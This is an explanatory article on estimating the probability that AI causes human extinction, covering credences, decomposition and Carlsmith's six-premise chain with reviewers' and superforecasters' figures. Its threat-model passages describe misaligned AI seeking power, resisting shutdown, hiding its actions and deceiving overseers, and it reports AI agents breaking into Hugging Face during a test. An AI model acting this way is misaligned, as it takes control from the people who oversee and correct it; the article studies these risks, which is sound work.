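# How to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction

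## What the probability means and why it is built from parts

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean human extinction. Others also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). The term may date from 2009. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (L'Express) traces it to a programmer in Boston and credits its spread to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone.

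The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a day he had the public agreement of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. In a post that CBS News reproduced in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the risk of AI causing human extinction over the next ten years at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. On 9 September the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the figure. NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*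 that Hinton considered 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Some reports misstated the estimate. L'Express attributed it to Coxon, who had warned about the end of the decade without giving a percentage, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changed Hubinger's deadline to 2030. The estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, as Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'*. It concerned future systems, and he considers the risk from present models low.

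Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objected to giving such estimates at all. He said the 10% was "not grounded on science" in an interview that Scribner (2026) covered in *Enough predictions*. Hinton had already conceded much of this in August, when he told CNN that such estimates are wild guesses. He replied to Huang in a Guardian interview in October. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview, says he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. So the two men agree that nobody has measured the risk, but disagree about whether an unmeasured number is worth stating.

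### A credence, not a frequency

Most familiar probabilities come either from the known rules of a system or from counting past cases. *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* (HuffPost Greece) gives an example of each. A ticket in the British National Lottery has about a 1 in 4.9 chance of winning some prize, which anyone can work out from the rules alone. Road accidents kill more than a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people each year, so the yearly risk per person is very roughly 0.01%.

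Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has never happened. A forecaster can instead look for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to stand in for the new one, much as an insurer judges a driver by the accidents of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) consider the usual candidates (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths) and argue that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They allow that uniqueness is a matter of degree, since every choice of reference class takes some judgement. But AI extinction is an extreme case, and it lacks the physical theory that lets astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids.

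The probability is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2036 is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A credence depends on what a person knows, so two people with different information can hold different credences without either having miscalculated. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are too weak a basis for public policy, but people do use them to weigh choices. The mathematician Gowers (2026) does not know how worried he ought to be, but he observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 times a population of more than 8 billion).

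### What makes a credence good or bad

A credence can be faulty even when nobody can look up the right answer, and the easiest fault to detect is inconsistency. Extinction by 2036 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2050, because if it happens by 2036 it has also happened by 2050. Extinction also cannot be more probable than the death of a billion people by the same date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. A reader cannot consistently accept both that figure and Hubinger's. Other estimates only appear to clash. Huang has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0%, as Attack of the Fanboy reported in *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. This is logically compatible with Hubinger's estimate, since all of Hubinger's probability could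 fall after 2030.

However, a person's credences can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Calibration measures how well credences match what happens. For example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims to which she gives 10% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts with clear outcomes, so Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has forecasters tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to check a prediction that everyone will die.

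Humanity's survival to 2036 would only weakly favor a low estimate of extinction by then over a higher one. Someone who had put extinction at 10% gave survival a probability of 0.9, and someone who had put it at 0.1% gave it 0.999, so survival was only 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as probable on the second view as on the first. We have to judge forecasters' calibration on other questions, such as smaller AI disasters or the dates at which AI reaches particular abilities. Huang calls the record of those who predict AI doom horrible. A tally of dated forecasts and their outcomes could support that claim, but nobody can yet score a forecast such as Hinton's 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Hinton gave that figure in the interview behind Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and described all such numbers as gut feelings.

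A good credence also changes by the right amount when relevant evidence comes in. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026) reports that Hinton once thought the danger lay 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. It adds that he gave no reason for the change, so nobody else can judge whether the revision was too large or too small.

Huang's 0% has the opposite defect if taken literally. To update on evidence, one multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zero times anything is zero, so nothing short of extinction itself could change his estimate. He may only have meant "negligible", and a small positive number would not have this problem. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1. To bring him down to even odds, evidence would have to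 be 9,999 times more probable if AI does not cause extinction than if it does.

### Three rules for combining probabilities

Three rules connect credences about separate claims, and a made-up example can illustrate all of them. A traveller has taken the train to the airport 100 times. The train ran late on 20 of those trips, and she missed her flight on 10 of those 20. On the 80 trips when the train was on time, she missed 2 flights.

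The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B, assuming A is true. It equals P(A and B) / P(A).

*The train is late on 20 trips, and she misses her flight on 10 of those.*
*P(missed flight given late train) = 10 / 20 = 0.5.*

The chain rule gives the probability that two things both happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

*The train is late with probability 0.2, and a late train makes her miss the flight half the time.*
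*P(late train and missed flight) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.*

The law of total probability adds up the probabilities of the different ways something can happen: P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A).

*She can miss the flight after a late train or after a punctual one.*
*P(missed flight) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.12.*

The usual mistake in applying the chain rule is to use the overall probability of B instead of the conditional probability. For the traveller, that would give 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, less than a quarter of the true figure, because a late train makes a missed flight more likely. The parts of an AI catastrophe are also positively correlated, so the same mistake would make the estimate of its probability too low.

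One of the September statements already has the form of a chain. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes two linked claims by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, most people could die. Turning this into a probability of extinction takes three numbers, which he didn't supply. Suppose, purely for illustration, a 0.4 chance that someone builds such a system within the decade, a 0.6 chance that people then lose control of it, and a 0.4 chance that this kills everyone rather than most people. The chain rule gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096.

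In the other 60% of cases, nobody builds badly aligned superintelligence, but someone might still use AI to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered virus. A 1% chance of that adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, which brings the total to 0.102, close to the number that caused the uproar. Breaking the estimate into parts lets readers dispute each assumption, though it doesn't show that 10% is correct. A reader who thinks the first number should be 0.1 instead of 0.4 gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.033.

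### The five sub-questions

Decomposition means splitting one question into sub-questions whose answers together give a probability for the whole. The probability of extinction by AI depends mostly on the answers to five sub-questions.

| Sub-question | What it asks | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How many arithmetic operations does it take to train a dangerous system, and when will developers be able to afford them? | When dangerous systems arrive |
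| Takeoff speed | How quickly does AI go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it? | How much time people have to react |
| Alignment difficulty | How hard is it to build highly capable AI that does not act against its developers' intentions in dangerous ways? | Whether the systems seek power |
| Governance response | Do developers and governments delay, restrict or correct dangerous systems in time? | Which systems go into use, and which faults people fix |
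| Offence-defence balance | How easy is it to cause harm with the technology compared with preventing or containing that harm? | Whether an attack succeeds |

The September dispute touched nearly all of these parts, usually several at once. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that today's systems cannot yet make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. How soon they do so depends partly on compute. In a follow-up quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hubinger explained that his worry about takeoff is superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His remark about the missing plan concerns alignment difficulty. Coxon's complaint about a race between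 companies belongs under governance, and Hinton's list of designed viruses and cyberattacks belongs under offence and defence.

The optimists' arguments fall under the same headings. On governance, they argue that people and institutions have adjusted to earlier threats, such as the Y2K bug, and fixed problems as they appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* On defence, they argue that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, so people could stop the most dangerous attempts. Hinton disputes this and argues that an AI could cause complete chaos just by talking to people.

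The answers depend on each other. If takeoff is fast, developers have less time to find and repair alignment failures, and legislators may have no time to act. If training a dangerous system takes little compute, more groups can do it and a government has more of them to watch. Governance also affects when dangerous systems arrive, since a binding limit on training would delay them. An early, visible alignment failure may also help by provoking a response, as Coxon hopes. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he called incidents such as the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, "warning shots" that could make deals between American labs more realistic. He still did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race.

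### What splitting the question gains

Estimating the parts separately lets a forecaster use different evidence for each. Nobody has data on extinctions by AI, but there are records of how much compute developers use, experiments in which models deceive their overseers, and histories of how governments handled other dangerous technologies. The parts are still credences, and some have much stronger evidence behind them than others. A forecaster who gives only a total can't show which ones. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is a reason to think alignment is harder, which raises the risk, and perhaps a reason to expect stronger governance, which lowers it. A forecaster who works with parts can include both effects and argue about their sizes.

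Breaking the probability into parts also helps to locate a disagreement. Estimates of extinction risk range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, and comparing the totals reveals little about why they differ. Gowers recalls that until recently his main argument against the danger was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. That argument bears on whether AI systems seek power, but not on the questions about compute and takeoff, or on the case of a human who uses AI as a weapon.

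Agreement on a total can be just as misleading. Suppose two people both say 10%, again with illustrative numbers. The first gives dangerous systems a 0.9 chance of arriving within the decade and extinction a 0.11 chance if they do (0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099). The second gives them a 0.2 chance of arriving and extinction a 0.5 chance if they do (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). If both then learn only that dangerous systems are certain to arrive within the decade, the first person's estimate rises to 11% and the second's to 50%.

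## Defining the event, the deadline and the assumptions

The first step in an estimate is to define the event, the deadline, the causes that count, and what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. Otherwise, readers can mistake estimates of different events for conflicting estimates of the same event, even when they come from one person. On the podcast Bankless, Paul Christiano said there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level might be as high as 50/50. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had 50% in its headline, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used 20%.

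### Four outcomes that people call doom

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three permanent outcomes. Extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse means humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means humans have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and rich. Any of these is an existential catastrophe. Mass death alone does not qualify, because the survivors of a disaster that killed billions could recover.

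Each outcome needs its own evidence. For extinction, a forecaster has to explain how the last people die, including those who live far from cities and depend little on modern infrastructure. For collapse or disempowerment, the hard part is showing that it would be permanent, since a society that hasn't recovered after a century might still recover later.

Changing the event can greatly change the estimate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing this by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute also asked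 how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The institute's short description of this question does not mention AI, so some of the increase may reflect pandemics or nuclear war.

### Christiano's separate probabilities

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for these events. He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave 20% to most humans (more than half) dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

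Adding the 22% and the 20% would count some futures twice, because he expected 11 of the 20 points to come from takeover. His estimates can be rearranged into outcomes that do not overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but a permanently damaged future | 15% |
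| None of these | 54% |

The figure for takeovers that most humans survive comes from subtraction (22 − 11). This assumes every takeover happens within the ten years, and Christiano told a reader that almost all of the takeover probability falls in that period.

Christiano's list doesn't include extinction. His probability for extinction in that period could be at most 20%, which is his probability that most humans die. The probability that a takeover would end in extinction is a separate estimate with its own evidence.

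Christiano warned that his numbers had only half a significant figure, and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same event on different days. That range spans a factor of two, nearly as large as the ratio between his 20% for the deaths of most humans and his 46% for a ruined future. But the second probability must always be at least as high as the first, because he counts the deaths of most humans as one way of ruining the future.

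### The deadline

The probabilities of extinction by 2035, by 2100 and ever are different quantities. According to one listener, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. The listener's own estimates were 60% and 10%, so the two men differed by a factor of five on doom but hardly at all on extinction by 2050.

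80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that AI experts put the probability of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. The article also mentions "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". The longer deadline explains part of the contrast with the 2100 estimates, and the change from extinction to catastrophe explains another part.

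If the annual risk is a constant *h*, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The rates below are illustrative, and the count of years starts in January 2027.

| Yearly risk | By end of 2035 (9 years) | By end of 2050 (24 years) | By end of 2100 (74 years) | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% | 31% | 99% |
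| 1% | 8.6% | 21.4% | 52.5% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years works only while the total is small. At 1% a year, it would give 74% by 2100 instead of 52.5%. The formula can also convert a total risk into a yearly one. Evan Hubinger's 10% over ten years equals about 1.05% a year. If that rate continued, which he did not claim, the risk by 2100 would be 54%.

A constant yearly rate is a poor assumption for AI, though it suits asteroids, whose danger is about the same from one year to the next. The risk of extinction from AI is low while systems are too weak to cause it, rises when dangerous ones arrive, and may then fall as people learn to control them or build better defences. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk is zero until 2030, 1% from 2030 to 2039, and 0.1% from 2040 onwards. The cumulative risk is then 5.9% by the end of 2035, 10.6% by 2050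 and 14.9% by 2100. Someone who knew only the 2050 figure and assumed a constant rate would get 29% by 2100, nearly twice as much.

"Ever" is an awkward deadline because any constant yearly risk above zero makes extinction certain eventually. Someone who thinks AI will probably never cause extinction therefore has to believe that the yearly risk will fall towards zero, fast enough that later years add little to the total.

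### Which causes count

Takeover is only one way AI could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss deliberate misuse, in which a system follows the instructions of a user who intends harm. In a war that AI triggers, people may fire the weapons themselves after automated systems have misread an event or left them too little time to check. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This leads most directly to disempowerment, so an extinction estimate should count only the cases where everyone then dies.

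These causes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition between developers often works through other mechanisms, for instance by shortening the tests that would have caught a dangerous system. A forecaster who adds "competition" as a separate cause may therefore count the same disaster twice.

On Christiano's list, the probability of most humans dying is 20%, or 11% if only takeover counts. He also thought it quite possible that AI would speed up technological change and that something else would kill people soon afterwards. He would not describe that as death "from AI", though other forecasters might. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up*, a discussion of AI that matches humans across most tasks, one participant gives a single-digit probability to AI systems suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, and a higher probability to extinction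 or disempowerment from any cause.

### Forecasts, warnings and sleepwalk bias

Unlike a warning about what happens if people do nothing, a forecast includes what they are likely to do about a danger. Christiano estimated a 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build if there are realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50% if there are none. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought 80–90% might be closer. But he found "no effort" hard to define, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe even when no law requires it.

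The law of total probability connects conditional risks to an overall forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that people either respond well, which cuts the risk to 5%, or don't respond, which leaves it at 50%. A forecast of 15% then implies a 78% chance of a good response (0.78 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15). Someone who accepts the same two risks but thinks a good response has only a 30% chance should forecast 36.5%.

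The condition needs careful wording. One of Christiano's readers put the probability of doom above 95% if efforts to prevent it prove inadequate. Christiano's own 50% assumed no effort, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Assuming that efforts prove inadequate already excludes most of the futures in which alignment is easy, because even a feeble effort would be enough in those.

Publishing a forecast can change the risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists' alarming predictions, which lead governments to adopt policies that make the worst outcomes less likely. It recommends publishing one prediction that assumes people respond and another that assumes they don't. A single forecast can also remain accurate if the forecaster allows for its effect. Suppose the risk is 30% when nobody publishes anything, and falls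 by half a percentage point for each point in the published figure. Publishing 30% would make the forecast wrong by lowering the risk to 15%, but a published forecast of 20% would be accurate because the risk would fall to 20%.

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people too often predict that others will sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K bug. He says this happens because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and because many speakers switch between predicting and warning without noticing.

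Readers responded with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis before the First World War and still failed, and before 2008 many traders trusted the authorities to prevent a financial crash. Schubert replied that he was describing an average tendency. Nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of past predictions, so the size of the bias is unknown. He later said that sleepwalking is more likely when the danger arrives too fast, is hard to observe or seems less pressing than other concerns, when the people who must act are in conflict, or when the problem proves harder than expected. Several of these conditions may apply to AI, and he named advanced AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe.

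Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, similarly complains that stories of AI catastrophe often assume an "inattentive humanity". He expects governments to regulate more strictly as AI grows more capable, though he accepts that the rules could be badly designed or that alignment could be too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve. His argument is a good reason to lower the probability in a warning that someone has presented as a forecast, but gives little reason to lower Christiano's 15%, which already allows for efforts to prevent takeover.

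### A question written out in full

For extinction by 2050, a well-specified question could read:

> Given the evidence available in October 2026, what is the probability that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive at the end of 31 December 2050, and that someone would have been alive if not for what AI systems did or helped people do? The estimate should include futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI and account for the precautions people are likely to take.

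| Clause | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "On the evidence available in October 2026" | Revisions in response to later events, which need a new date |
| "no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive" | Mass death with survivors, collapse, disempowerment, and a last group that can no longer have children; digital successors do not count as survivors |
| "at the end of 31 December 2050" | A takeover in 2049 whose last victims die in 2051 |
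| "but for what AI systems did or helped people to do" | Asteroids, natural pandemics, wars that would have killed everyone anyway, and disasters that AI merely failed to prevent |
| "Include futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI" | Estimates that take the arrival of such AI for granted |
| "allow for whatever precautions people are likely to take" | Warnings about a world that does nothing |

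The cause clause covers takeover, misuse, AI-triggered war and gradual loss of control alike, provided that everyone dies.

Christiano did not answer this question, but his 46% can be roughly converted. Restricting the event to the deaths of most humans lowers it to 20%. If, for illustration, everyone dies in 70% of those cases, the figure falls to 14%. His ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, so the deadline matters too. Suppose his figures assume that powerful AI arrives, and that it has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2040 and a 15% chance of arriving from 2041 to 2050. Suppose also that if it arrives in the later period, half of any resulting extinctions happen before the deadline. The result is (0.6 + 0.15 × 0.5) × 0.14 = 0.0945, or about 9%. Counting only takeover would reduce it to about 5%.

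## Multiplying a chain of steps: Carlsmith's six premises

An estimate has a conjunctive structure if it applies the chain rule to steps that must all happen for disaster to follow. The standard example is the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the danger into six premises and estimated the probability of disaster by 2070 at about 5%.

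The 5% is the probability of an existential catastrophe in which AI disempowers humanity, not the probability of extinction. It leaves out disasters in which people use AI as a weapon.

### What an APS system is

The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It need not match humans at everything.
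- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A thermostat does not do this. Nor does a text generator that writes a business plan on request, unless it chooses its output to further some objective.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. It could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves but lacks this property, because its model covers only the Go board.

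Together these properties give a system a reason to seek power and some ability to get it. Power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with faulty objectives will usually do better by its own standards if it gains resources and avoids shutdown. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which AIs playing hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding.

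Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. A faulty system that runs an electrical grid might send power to one town and neglect another without making any plan to take over more computers. That would be harmful, but people could correct it. He worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which a system pursues control or resources in ways its designers did not intend.

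### The premises and their product

Each credence below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
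| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the first premise, Carlsmith relied on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research and expert opinion. One model he cited, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, puts the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. He did not argue for his number at length and invited readers to substitute their own.

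His main reason for the second premise is that planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want AI to do, such as running a company. He also counts it as an incentive if APS systems are merely the cheapest way to get that work done, just as people would have an incentive to make flammable tables if those were the cheapest kind, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work without adding up to an APS system.

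The third premise is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that do but still seem attractive to deploy. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith thinks a system that behaves well in every physically possible situation would be very hard to build with present methods, which select for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives. He is much less sure that the narrower goal would be so hard. Training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and testing should expose many faults before deployment, unless a system successfully hides them. But developers could misjudge a profitable system, or deploy it despite its faults because a competitor might deploy one first.

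If the first three premises hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody will want to use, so Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65%. He expects less cautious developers to take the risk and others to follow, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first and prompt some response, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

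Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of humanity losing control of the world. After damage on that scale, governments might ban certain systems or developers might recall them, especially if capabilities were rising slowly. The sixth premise is mostly a judgement about value. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future might reject it, but Carlsmith thinks the systems probably wouldn't create one.

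To estimate the probability of extinction, a forecaster can replace the sixth premise with the probability that disempowerment ends in everyone's death. The first five premises multiply to 5.4%, so an illustrative 50% for that last step would give 5.4% × 0.5 = 2.7%.

### Carlsmith's own cautions

Carlsmith warned that he had not defined the premises precisely enough for a proper forecast. Two people could disagree about "strong incentives" because they mean different things by the phrase. When he put low-end and high-end estimates into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

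He called the product a lower bound because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But the product is a lower bound only if his six credences are right, and they could all be too high.

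One reason to suspect that Carlsmith's estimates are too high is that the friends and colleagues with whom he most discusses the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, as he is himself. He also felt that stories as specific as this one usually turn out to be wrong. Some critics suspect the opposite bias, because multiplying a long chain of probabilities may itself push the answer down.

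In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed.

### How the reviewers filled in the chain

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, published comments on the report. Eleven of them gave probabilities for the six premises, though two each left one premise blank. The last column shows the overall probability each reviewer stated, which may not equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

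| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
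| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

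The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest total. He used a shorter version of the chain from the report's appendix, which keeps the first premise, drops the one about incentives and merges the last three into one. Carlsmith's credences for that version are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's. Soares thought even that was too low, partly because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises.

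Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. He distrusted estimates made by multiplying many stages, and he gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself.

Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both estimated 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but thought great damage was almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer considered APS systems very likely and alignment hard, but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

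Much of the argument between optimists and pessimists is about how easily people could correct misaligned AI systems. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy, because people would have other AI systems on their side, as well as better cybersecurity and control over computing power. He made exceptions for an extremely rapid rise in capabilities and for long, coordinated deception by many systems. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of optimism that useful warnings might never come.

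Soares thought there was only a narrow range of abilities at which an AI could do enormous damage and still be stopped. He argued that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of the machine's effect, so danger could arrive suddenly. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, yet early ones flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. He added that it is harder to describe how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Someone who agrees with Soares should give the fifth premise a high probability, because damage on the scale described in the fourth would leave little time to respond.

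### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assign probabilities to the same premises. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that employed Carlsmith, supported the work with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report and answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The table compares the medians of these final answers with Carlsmith's credences and with the median of the reviewers who answered each premise separately.

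| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including the fourth premise brings the products closer, to 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Including the fifth lowers them to 0.5% and 5.4%.

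The largest disagreement is about whether people would regain control after AI systems had done great damage. Carlsmith's credence that they would not is eight times the superforecasters'. His credences in the fourth and sixth premises are 2.6 and 2.4 times theirs. The gap on the sixth matters less for an estimate of extinction, since that premise is mostly about ethics.

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer to the overall question was 1%. The reviewers' medians multiply to 9%, but the median of their twelve totals is about 3%. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's view. To summarise a group, it is better to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

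The superforecasters' answers moved Carlsmith only somewhat towards lower estimates. He did not find most of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much success on short-range questions indicates about accuracy on a question about 2070.

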